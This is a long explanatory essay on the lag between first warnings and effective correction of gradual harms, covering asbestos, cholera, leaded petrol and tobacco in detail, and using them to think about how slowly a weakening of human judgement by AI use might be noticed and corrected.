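# How long gradual harms go uncorrected after the first warnings, and what this implies for AI's effects on human judgement

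## What counts as a lag between warning and correction

Some harms build up slowly through small doses, and nobody falls ill on a particular day. Years or decades can pass between the first well-founded warning about such a harm and the first measure that substantially reduces it. This period is the correction lag. Researchers have traced it for asbestos, leaded petrol, tobacco and a few dozen other hazards, nearly all of them physical.

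Artificial intelligence raises the same question about a less tangible harm. If AI use is slowly weakening human judgement, how long would it take to notice and correct? People now use AI systems to write, summarise, look things up, check arguments and get advice, and one worry is that those who hand over so much of their thinking gradually get worse at it. AI's record is too short to show how long correction would take. Older cases can give a rough estimate, but only if the lag is measured between the same two points in each.

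### Harms that are hard to see

A harm is diffuse when it is spread thinly across many people, so that hardly anyone can trace an individual case to the cause. Everyone on a busy street breathes traffic fumes, for example, but no doctor can blame one resident's cough on one car. A harm is cumulative when it grows with repeated or prolonged exposure. A person can lose much of their hearing after ten years of evenings with loud headphones, though a single evening does little damage.

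An epistemic effect is an effect, good or bad, on how people form beliefs, reason, judge evidence or acquire knowledge. For example, someone who gets all their news from one opinionated friend, and eventually stops asking how the friend knows, has suffered a bad epistemic effect. If AI gradually weakened people's judgement, the harm would be diffuse, cumulative and epistemic.

Part of that worry concerns skill. Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce one's own mental work. It can be harmless, as with a shopping list, but it sometimes leads to deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a bookkeeper who used to add columns in her head may no longer be able to after ten years of using spreadsheets. Her trainee, who has used spreadsheets from the first day, may never learn to do it at all. This failure to acquire a skill is probably harder to detect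 than deskilling. An examiner can compare the bookkeeper with her own earlier results, but can compare the trainee only with people who trained without the tool, and they become scarce once everybody uses it.

### Five dates and four intervals

Five dates make the cases comparable:

- **Start of exposure (t₀):** people begin to meet the product or practice in quantity.
- **First credible warning (t₁):** the earliest dated statement by a competent observer that gives a reason or data for expecting the harm.
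- **Strong evidence (t₂):** independent studies agree well enough that most specialists accept the harm.
- **First binding rule (t₃):** the earliest legally enforceable measure aimed at the harm, whether or not it worked.
- **Effective correction (t₄):** exposure or harm has measurably and lastingly fallen.

The whole time from first exposure to correction is then a sum of four intervals:

t₄ − t₀ = (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃)

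The four intervals typically consist of detection, attribution (showing that the suspected cause is the actual cause), decision and enforcement, in that order. The correction lag, t₄ − t₁, excludes detection because nobody can ignore a warning that has not yet been given. Dividing the total into intervals matters because two forty-year lags can have quite different causes. For example, scientists may have spent most of one lag looking for proof, while in the other they may have had proof early and governments did not act on it.

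Choosing the dates that start and end a lag takes some judgement. Asbestos is one of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring people who breathed it, and the UK government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a lag of 100 years. But more harms became known in between. A slide presentation for the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), dates the scarring disease asbestosis to 1929, lung cancer to 1954 and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, to 1959. A lag measured for mesothelioma alone would therefore start in 1959 and last 39 years.

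The end date is also hard to define. At about the time of the ban, asbestos was still killing some 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom. The European Environment Agency cites a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 more asbestos cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years, all from exposure that had already happened. Because exposure can fall decades before the harm does, the definition above counts a fall in either one as correction.

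The dates do not always come in order, either. In London in 1849, the physician John Snow published a pamphlet arguing that cholera spread through contaminated water. In the outbreak of 1854, he found that nearly all of the 83 people who had died near Golden Square in the first days had drunk from one pump, in Broad Street. On 7 September he recommended taking the pump out of use, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. Most specialists still thought he was wrong. The Royal College of Physicians had called his theory "untenable", and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the bacterium until 1884. If strong evidence dates from 1884, which is probably too late, the decision interval is minus thirty years, though the arithmetic still works. The lag for that one pump was a day if the warning was Snow's recommendation, or five years if it was his pamphlet.

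### What fills the intervals

The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume contained 14 case studies, and its second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added 20 more, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. CHE classes twelve of the 34 as environmental chemicals and eight as ecosystem problems such as acid rain and collapsing fish stocks. The rest include asbestos, medicines, additives to fuel and animal feed, and sources of radiation. None of the 34 is about a lost skill or a mistaken belief, although some of the substances, such as lead, damage children's brains.

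For the first volume, the agency asked each author four questions. When was the first credible scientific early warning? What did regulators and others do or fail to do about it, and when? What were the costs and benefits, and who bore them? What can later decision-makers learn? (Authors in 2013 worked from seven questions instead.) The answer to the first question gives t₁, and the answer to the second largely establishes t₃ and t₄. Neither question directly covers when exposure began or when the evidence became strong.

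Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it, and Peter Infante had carried out the first cohort study of workers exposed to benzene. They knew the material very well, but they were not neutral about whether people should have listened sooner. The European Environment Agency said openly that its authors held strong views.

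*Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency chapter that turns the 2001 cases into advice for policy-makers, puts the usual gap between identifying a problem and acting effectively on it at many years or decades, and "in some cases over a century". Its examples also give a rough idea of how that time was spent.

Harms were detected slowly largely because nobody was looking for them. Evidence that benzene and asbestos harmed people had begun to accumulate by the end of the nineteenth century, but no one systematically monitored exposed workers, even though the methods of the day would have allowed it for asbestos. The editors suspect that people tacitly assumed any serious harm would become obvious soon enough.

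Attribution stalled when obvious studies started late. Vets in Britain identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in 1986. The official position relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie, the related sheep disease, did not begin until 1996. Meanwhile, the government kept citing the absence of evidence of harm.

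Some decisions were slow because existing information never reached the people who needed it. Trials in 1953 showed that DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, did not reduce the risk in certain groups of mothers and was harmful. Few people seem to have taken this in, and bans followed only 20 to 30 years later, after doctors had found a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken the drug. In other cases, including asbestos and acid rain, decision-makers heard the warnings but put short-term economic and political interests first. Acting usually costs identifiable firms money soon, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and falls on no one in particular. The preface to the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of information.

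Enforcement took time because conditions arose that the rules' drafters had not imagined. Regulators assumed that PCBs, which are long-lasting industrial chemicals, would stay inside closed equipment, but some leaked, and some people dumped them illegally. British controls on BSE (mad cow disease) relied on slaughterhouses changing their practices more thoroughly than they did.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

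Much of this delay stems from confusion about what it means not to know something. Both volumes use a distinction that Brian Wynne published in 1992 and Andrew Stirling developed in 1997, according to *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP* (Wynne, 2019). The PP is the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act on a serious threat before they have full proof.

Under risk, people know both the possible effects and how likely they are, and can calculate the risk by multiplying the probability of an effect by its consequences (R = p × C). Under uncertainty, they know what might happen but have no sound basis for estimating the probabilities. Under ignorance, they don't know some of the important effects at all, so they cannot ask the right questions. In the European Environment Agency's examples, asbestos has been a matter of risk since 1965, and antibiotics in animal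 feed, which may breed resistant bacteria that infect people, have been a matter of uncertainty since 1969. The effect on the ozone layer of CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, was a matter of ignorance until 1974, when chemists first proposed a mechanism.

These states fit the five dates fairly well. The first credible warning ends ignorance, at least for those who hear it, and strong evidence turns much of the uncertainty into risk. The fit is imperfect because knowledge spreads unevenly. *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes ignorance across a whole society from "institutional ignorance", where somebody has the relevant facts but the decision-makers do not. More research helps with society-wide ignorance, but the remedy for institutional ignorance is better communication, which should be quicker.

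People have already identified the harm AI might do to human judgement, so its effect is no longer a case of ignorance and looks more like one of uncertainty. A government that waits to act until the risk has been calculated is choosing to wait through the whole attribution interval, however long that is.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known explanation of why correction tends to come late is David Collingridge's, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, he argued, people could control it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design or use, but could not have foreseen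 smog or lead in petrol. Today the problems are well known, but changing the car means changing roads, suburbs, fuel supply and much else that has grown up around it. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

The dilemma means that the length of the later intervals between the five dates depends partly on the length of the earlier ones. The longer detection and attribution take, the more people build their habits and businesses around the technology, which will tend to lengthen decision and enforcement as well. Adding up typical intervals may therefore underestimate the total lag for a technology that spreads fast.

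Collingridge advised people to stop trying to predict and to favour choices that are easy to reverse, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix. Croy (1996) objects in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that reversibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes are likely to be, so the advice is no use if prediction is impossible. Croy argues instead that prediction comes in degrees. Forecasters in 1990 could not have foreseen everything that would follow from electric cars, but they could do far better than forecasters in 1908.

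The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the stronger objection that history refutes the extreme form of the dilemma. Industrial countries have brought many technological risks under control, often late but not hopelessly so. The article argues that delay depends less on how new the technology is than on how new the mechanism of harm is. Nobody in 1908 could have predicted that lead would be added to petrol, but physicians had long known that lead was a poison. The article predicts more trouble where the harm depends on how people choose to use a technology, and where the technology is hard to define, as with artificial intelligence. AI's effect on judgement seems to have both problems.

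### Which histories to compare

A forecast of this sort needs a reference class, the set of past cases it is based on. No past case matches AI closely, so it is sensible to use several that each share something with it. Leaded petrol caused diffuse, cumulative damage to the mind. The evidence against tobacco was strong early, but correction still took decades, so tobacco is a good case for studying the decision interval on its own. Airline pilots' reliance on automation is the nearest precedent for deskilling. Social media is the nearest precedent for a dispute over what a technology is doing to its users while most of them keep using it.

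Collecting only scandals would make every lag look long, so the set also includes vinyl chloride (the raw material of PVC plastic) and CFCs. Governments acted quickly on both once they had a clear warning.

False alarms, meaning warnings about harms that turned out not to exist or to be negligible, also need to be counted. The 2001 *Late lessons* volume includes none, which biases any estimate drawn from it. After a disaster, anyone who warned of it early always appears to have been right. People who hear a warning about AI today lack that hindsight, so they need to know how often such warnings turn out to be false alarms, as well as how long correction took when the warnings were true.

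Some harms are also still uncorrected. If a researcher gave the first credible warning in 2010 and nobody has corrected the harm by 2026, the lag is at least sixteen years. Statisticians call this a censored case. Leaving such cases out would make correction look faster than it is, because the harms that take longest to correct are the most likely to still be uncorrected.

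## Leaded petrol: a gradual harm to the mind, 1922 to 2021

Leaded petrol is probably the closest past case to a gradual weakening of human judgement. Lead from car exhausts slightly lowered the intelligence of a great many children, hardly any of whom looked ill. The first warning came nearly four months before the fuel went on sale, but American children's exposure did not start to fall until more than fifty years later.

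In 1786, Benjamin Franklin wrote about lead poisoning among tradesmen and remarked on "how long a useful Truth may be known and exist" before anyone acts on it. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, date the letter to 1818, 28 years after Franklin's death. Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005) gives the right year. Needleman and Gee's chapter is a very full account, but Needleman was a prominent lead researcher whom the industry had attacked, so its more contested claims need checking against other sources.

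### The first warnings

In December 1921, engineers at General Motors discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound, to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Knocking is the rattle of fuel burning too abruptly in the cylinder, and it limited engines' power and efficiency. Two to four grams, costing about a penny, were enough to treat a gallon.

William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, wrote to the US Public Health Service on 11 October 1922 to warn of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust from exhausts to hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that an assistant surgeon general then wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The division head preferred to rely on the industry's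 data.

The industry had no experimental data on whether leaded petrol was safe. Thomas Midgley of General Motors told the Public Health Service that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923.

The lead additive is far more dangerous when concentrated, and the first people it harmed were the workers who made it. In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 others had severe symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations. A supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane "because they worked too hard". It soon emerged that at least six more workers had died at two other plants.

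New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned the fuel only two years after Clark's letter. These bans were the first binding rules, but even New York City's, one of the longest, ended within about four years.

### The conference of May 1925

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, made the most accurate prediction. He said that "conditions will grow worse so gradually", and lead poisoning would develop so insidiously, that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Needleman and Gee date these words to the Surgeon General's conference of May 1925, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates them to a speech a month earlier. By the mid-1930s, at least 70% of American petrol contained lead.

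Surgeon General Hugh Cumming brought industry, labour and health experts together in Washington on 20 May. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), the Secretary of the Interior expected the discussions to take several days. They finished in one day, as Henderson and some others had wanted. Henderson's reason was that he and his colleagues were paying their own expenses.

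Cumming began by saying that no federal law would let his service restrict the fuel, even if it proved harmful. Henderson pointed out that the government already had such powers over food.

The companies' representatives argued that leaded petrol saved scarce oil, and they blamed the deaths on the workers' own carelessness. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God". General Motors and its partners had set up the corporation to sell the additive.

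Henderson argued mainly that lead accumulates in the body. Some painters and typesetters already carried as much as their bodies could cope with, he said, so a little more from the street could make a great many of them ill. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and one of the country's leading authorities on lead, said it was possible to control conditions inside a factory but not across a whole country.

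Most of the public health specialists disagreed with Henderson and Hamilton. They thought it unfair to ban a useful product without definite proof of harm. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that if leaded petrol were dangerous, 27 months of public use should already have produced some poisonings. He was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, and had privately agreed with a colleague who thought lead had "no business in the human body".

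Robert Kehoe, a physician working for the industry, said the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show that it was an actual hazard, but would not give it up on the basis of opinion. His offer set the terms of the debate for the next forty years. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, points out that this suited the companies whether or not the fuel was harmful. They would have been right to keep selling a harmless fuel, and they could keep selling a harmful one for the very long time it would take to prove the harm, while the public bore the risk.

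The conference did not seriously discuss alternatives, although some existed. In October 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol blended with 30% alcohol, which also prevented knock. By April 1925 he was telling chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Kovarik, who has studied the companies' internal papers, considers this claim deceitful. Midgley had put the price of alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, so cost may have been a real obstacle, but the Ford Motor Company, a competitor of General Motors, reported a price of 10 to 20 cents in 1925.

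### Seven months and 252 people

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had to report by January 1926, so it could manage only a small study, of 252 men in Ohio:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
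| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

The committee found some damage to red blood cells but no outward signs of lead poisoning in the men who worked with leaded petrol. It concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

This study could have detected obvious illness in working men after about two years, but not a small loss of intelligence in children, because it included no children. The committee knew its evidence was thin. It warned that wider use might create conditions quite unlike those it had studied, and that longer exposure might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". (Needleman and Gee quote this without the word "less", which reverses its meaning.) The committee urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research.

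The Public Health Service never did that research. Kehoe suggested that the industry, rather than the taxpayer, should pay for further studies, and it did. The service recommended a limit on the lead in each gallon, which Ethyl accepted voluntarily, and sales resumed in June 1926. Newspapers and the public took the report to mean that leaded petrol was safe.

### Why the harm stayed invisible

For about the next forty years, people paid by the industry did nearly all the research on lead in petrol. Kehoe became medical director of Ethyl and head of a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that the lead and car companies had built for him. The university paid him one dollar a year, and the industry paid the rest of his salary. He boasted that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. Industry funding does not by itself make a result wrong, but it left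 few outsiders in a position to find Kehoe's mistakes.

Kehoe's most important mistake concerned control groups, the unexposed people or animals with which researchers compare the exposed ones. He had already made it by the 1925 conference, where he described putting leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and leaving others untreated. When he killed some of them and measured the lead in their bodies, the two groups had almost the same amount. He had moved the animals in bad weather to a room where the company stored used cans of tetraethyl lead, and contaminated dust had probably got into their food. Kehoe admitted that this had "completely" spoiled the experiment. Henderson replied that it was a fair illustration of what would happen wherever people left lead lying about.

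Kehoe then did much the same with people, comparing workers who handled tetraethyl lead with men in other jobs at the same plant, whom he classed as unexposed. The second group also had lead in their excreta, and he concluded that the lead could not be doing much harm. Critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for a better comparison group in a farming village outside Mexico City. The villagers also had lead in their food, utensils and bodies. He took this as proof that lead was a natural part of human life, rather than asking how it had got there.

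A little arithmetic shows how much harm a contaminated control group can hide. Suppose that each unit of lead in the body costs a child *k* IQ points, that city children carry *E* units and that the control group carries *C*. Then:

true loss = *k* × *E*

loss the study finds = *k* × (*E* − *C*)

If *k* is 0.25, *E* is 20 and *C* is 15, the city children have lost 5 points, but the study finds a loss of only 1.25. Three-quarters of the harm has disappeared because the control group has suffered it too. If everyone carries the same amount, the study finds nothing at all. (AI researchers could face the same difficulty once hardly anyone is left who does not use it.)

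Kehoe and his colleagues also measured the wrong thing. They looked for deaths and severe symptoms such as convulsions. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, had objected at the conference that investigators also needed to know about mental and physical disabilities among survivors. Kehoe believed that lead was harmless below a threshold, which he put at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dl) for young children. That is nearly six times the level in the average American child in 1976. A child who loses a few IQ points has no symptoms that a doctor could recognise, and nobody can know how well that child would otherwise have done.

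These errors reinforced each other. Everyone carried lead, so comparisons showed little harm. This let Kehoe call the usual level "normal", by which he meant both common and safe. As petrol consumption grew, the usual level rose with it, so a dangerous amount could still look ordinary.

### Patterson and the 1966 hearings

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, broke this circle from outside health research. He had worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. To do this he had to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he found it everywhere, including in his own hair. He began to wonder how much of it was natural.

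In 1965 Patterson published an estimate that the average American's body contained at least 100 times the natural amount of lead. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, while city air contained more than 1 microgram, over 2,000 times as much. He suggested that scientists call modern lead levels "typical" instead of "normal". If he was right, the Mexican villagers Kehoe had treated as an unexposed group had been exposed too.

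Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal. He recommended publishing it, but only so that other scientists could demolish it in public, and he called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology.

Both men testified in June 1966 at hearings on air pollution before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee. Kehoe repeated that there was no evidence of danger to the public. Patterson argued that the body responds to lead along a continuum, with classical poisoning at one extreme and no sudden point at which harm begins. He also criticised the Public Health Service for working so closely with the industry, which had so much at stake in the question.

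Patterson had good evidence that lead exposure was unnaturally high. He had not measured any damage to health, but he inferred that it was likely, and he turned out to be right. The hearings were still important. The Surgeon General told the senators that children and pregnant women might be particularly vulnerable, and public money for research on lead in children followed in the early 1970s.

### The federal rule of 1973

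The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the legal power that Cumming had lacked. Two young recruits, Bridbord and Hanson, did much of the work on lead. They recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that they got the job because nobody else was available, and that many colleagues expected them to fail.

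The EPA's first proposal to reduce lead in petrol, in February 1972, relied on an equation linking lead in air to lead in blood. Both industry and independent scientists criticised the equation because people also took in lead from other sources. The agency proposed the rule again in January 1973, arguing instead that lead from exhaust settled in dirt and dust, which small children swallowed. It chose not to rely on Patterson's work, partly because his findings did not show how much harm a given amount of leaded petrol did, and partly because the industry had put so much effort into attacking him. The federal health department opposed the rule and said there was "no firm evidence" of harm to the general public.

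An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, went to court to force a decision, and the EPA issued the rule on 6 December 1973. The rule was meant to cut lead emissions by 60–65% between 1971 and 1980. The industry sued, and a three-judge appeal panel struck the rule down in January 1975. The full court reversed that decision in March 1976, ruling that the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to prevent harm without first proving that it had occurred. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

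The court had rejected Kehoe's terms from 1925 before there was strong evidence about lead's effect on children's intelligence. The federal rule therefore came before the proof, as the removal of the Broad Street pump handle had in 1854.

### Milk teeth and IQ

Lead in blood mostly reflects recent exposure, so a child who took in a lot of lead as a toddler may have an unremarkable blood test at seven. Needleman realised that milk teeth show exposure over a longer period. He and his colleagues collected them from more than 2,000 children in the first two years of school in two towns near Boston, and asked teachers, who did not know the lead levels, to rate the children's behaviour. They then gave detailed tests to 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead and 100 whose teeth contained little. In a 1979 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they reported that the high-lead group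 scored about 4.5 IQ points lower, a difference that remained after they allowed for factors such as the parents' intelligence and social class. Teachers also rated children with more lead as more distractible.

Needleman and Gee later wrote that the average IQ of "this group of children" fell by 5 points. That is misleading, because the study compared two groups at one time and did not track any child's score over time. It also could not rule out every other difference between the families as the cause.

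In the early 1980s, researchers working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and in 1991 he faced a formal misconduct inquiry. Kovarik reports that the EPA and the inquiry both cleared him, but Kovarik is sympathetic to Needleman and also contributed to the European Environment Agency's chapter. A long-term study in New Zealand provides a better check on Needleman's findings. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008) reports that in 1988 this study also found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance.

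Many specialists were not convinced at first. A British government committee could reach no clear conclusion in 1980, and advisers to the Medical Research Council wrote in 1988 that the evidence was consistent with a small effect but did not prove one. The evidence probably became strong, in the sense used here, in about 1990. In 2005 an international team that included Needleman pooled seven studies and found a loss of about six IQ points as blood lead rose from under 1 to 10 µg/dl. The loss over the next 10 µg/dl was considerably smaller. IQ therefore fell fastest at levels once thought safe, and few American children had blood lead that low until the phase-out of leaded petrol had begun.

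A loss of 5 IQ points makes little difference to most individuals, but it greatly changes the number of people at the extremes. IQ scores roughly follow a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 70 is two standard deviations below the mean and 130 is two above it. If the mean falls to 95 and the curve keeps its shape, 70 is only (95 − 70) ÷ 15 = 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, and 130 is (130 − 95) ÷ 15 = 2.33 above it.

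| | Mean of 100 | Mean of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Share below 70 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Share above 130 | 2.3% | 1.0% |

In a population of one million, about 25,000 more people would score below 70, and about 13,000 fewer would score above 130. The calculation assumes that everybody loses the same amount, but children near busy roads or in houses with old lead paint lost more than others.

The average loss across a whole population was probably smaller than 5 points. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each. This includes lead from all sources, of which petrol was a major one. On the same assumptions as before, a fall of 2.6 points would raise the share of people with an IQ below 70 from 2.3% to 3.4%.

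### How catalytic converters helped

Much of the correction came from a rule with a different purpose. The Clean Air Act also required car makers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel by 90%. The best way to do this was to fit a catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases as they pass over a platinum surface, but lead ruins the platinum. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, announced in 1970 that it would fit converters and that lead would have to be removed from petrol. A separate EPA rule then made filling stations supply unleaded petrol for the new cars, which began to appear in about 1975.

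Between 1976 and 1980, lead use in American petrol fell by about half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. These parallel falls were the best evidence yet that petrol had been a major source of the lead in people's blood, which the industry had always denied. The average young child's blood lead fell from 13.7 µg/dl in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000.

It is hard to say how much of this the health rule achieved on its own, because it took effect just as the new cars were arriving. Bridbord and Hanson argue that the rule sped up the change by reducing the lead in fuel for older cars, and was insurance in case someone invented a converter that could tolerate lead. Their argument about older cars has some support, since 40% of petrol sold in 1985 was still leaded and limits on its lead content then tightened sharply. But converters gave car makers a reason to want unleaded petrol, and split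 them from the lead industry. Without converters, the EPA would have faced much stronger opposition.

Europe followed a similar course. Germany limited lead in petrol from 1972 on health grounds, but Europe decided to require lead-free petrol only when two separate campaigns coincided. In Britain, the pressure group CLEAR campaigned about children's health. In April 1983 a Royal Commission recommended lead-free petrol, and the government, with an election approaching, agreed within half an hour. Germany had become worried about dying forests and wanted to reduce nitrogen oxides from cars with catalytic converters, which need lead-free petrol. The two countries backed the same European directive, which passed in 1985. Nigel Haigh, in the European Environment Agency's chapter, calls the timing "pure chance".

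New Zealand was slow to remove lead from petrol even though it had other countries' evidence. Its petrol had the highest lead content in the world in 1974, and a government advisory board recommended removing the lead in 1981. Officials wanted a national survey of blood lead first, and doubted that foreign findings applied to a country with such clean air. In the early 1980s the country's only refinery also chose new equipment that limited how much unleaded petrol it could make, a small example of the entrenchment Collingridge described. Sales of leaded petrol ended in 1996. Japan, by contrast, had introduced unleaded petrol in 1972, and by 1981 leaded petrol made up less than 3% of sales there.

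Virtually every country used leaded petrol at its peak in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Algeria was the last to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021, nearly 99 years after Clark's letter.

For the United States alone, the correction lag was 54 to 58 years, depending on which year of the 1976–1980 fall in exposure is counted as the end. The federal rule came after 51 years, and for most of that time hardly anyone independent of the industry was looking for the harm. After Patterson published his measurements in 1965, the federal rule took eight years and a large fall in exposure took at most fifteen.

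## Tobacco: decades of delay after the evidence was strong

People bought cigarettes because they liked them, as they now choose AI tools, whereas hardly anyone chose to breathe lead. For about forty years hardly anyone outside the lead industry studied lead's effects, but independent researchers published good evidence in 1950 that smoking caused lung cancer, and most specialists accepted it by 1964. Even so, it took until about 1990 for Americans' smoking to fall by as large a proportion as the lead in their blood fell between 1976 and 1980.

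### The studies of 1950

Some doctors had suspected tobacco much earlier. Isaac Adler, who wrote the first monograph on lung cancer in 1912, named it as a possible cause, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. In 1939 a German researcher, Franz Müller, compared 86 men with lung cancer to 86 healthy men of similar ages. Three of the patients and 14 of the healthy men were non-smokers. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that English-speaking scientists rarely cited this work until much later, partly because of the war. Müller's paper is probably the first credible warning, since Adler offered little more than a suspicion.

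Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought they had simply become better at diagnosing it. Others blamed exhaust fumes or the tar on new roads. Richard Doll, who began investigating the rise in 1948 with the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, also suspected something to do with cars.

They used a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with the pasts of people who don't. This is much quicker than following healthy people until some of them fall ill. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, reported on 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals. For each of them, an interviewer also questioned a patient of the same sex and about the same age who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. The results for men were:

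| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Men with other diseases | 622 | 27 |

At first sight the difference looks small, because nearly all the men in both groups smoked. The odds ratio shows how large it really was:

(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

Because the disease is fairly rare, this means that smokers were roughly 14 times as likely as non-smokers to get it. Thun (2005) points out in *When truth is unwelcome* that researchers in 1950 did not yet have this method of estimating relative risk. Doll and Hill did estimate, on assumptions they called speculative, that the risk rose roughly in proportion to the number of cigarettes smoked each day.

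The interviewers nearly always knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer, and might have questioned them harder about smoking. Mistaken hospital diagnoses made it possible to check for this bias. The interviewers had believed that 209 patients had lung cancer when they did not, and those patients' smoking habits closely matched those of the other patients without the disease. It remained puzzling that lung cancer patients were no more likely than others to say that they inhaled.

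Ernst Wynder, an American medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon, had published similar results four months earlier. Of 605 men with lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, as were 14.6% of other male hospital patients of similar ages. Just over half of the men with cancer smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19% of the others. Graham was a heavy smoker and had doubted that the study was worth doing. He quit smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

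### Why the effect was hard to see

Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 30 years or more after a person starts smoking, so the deaths in any year mostly reflect how people smoked a generation earlier. The average American adult smoked about 1,500 cigarettes in 1930 and about 3,500 in 1950. If deaths follow consumption by 20 years, the death rate in 1950 was only about 43% (1,500 ÷ 3,500) of what it would eventually reach if smoking stayed at the 1950 level.

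The delay between smoking and lung cancer also misled people who compared the two trends directly. Doll (2000), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, recalls that tobacco had seemed an unlikely cause because consumption per person had risen only slightly. Cigarettes had largely replaced pipes and cigars, and nobody saw why cigarette smoke should be so much worse. The trends fit better when the delay is included. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Retour sur le lien entre tabac et cancer du poumon* cites a commentary by Peter Bach, who observed that lung cancer deaths rose fourfold in the three decades before 1950 and that cigarette consumption had risen by a similar proportion twenty years earlier.

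Smoking was also so common that it seemed normal. At the end of the Second World War, 80% of middle-aged British men smoked regularly, and doctors regarded a "smoker's cough" as harmless. Doll and Hill's comparison group included patients with bronchitis and heart disease, some of whom were ill because they smoked. This made smoking look less dangerous than it was, much as Kehoe's contaminated control groups had hidden the harm from lead.

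The British paper received little publicity. Most of the clinicians and cancer researchers advising the Ministry of Health did not believe that smoking caused lung cancer, and they recommended against publicising the findings in case they frightened people. Thun adds that most doctors smoked. The tobacco companies had not yet organised their campaign of denial, so they did not create the disbelief, though they later prolonged it.

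Doll and Hill then sent questionnaires to about 60,000 British doctors and followed the 40,000 or so who replied. By 1956, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers and 166 per 100,000 among the heaviest smokers. In the United States, Cuyler Hammond set out to disprove the link but confirmed it.

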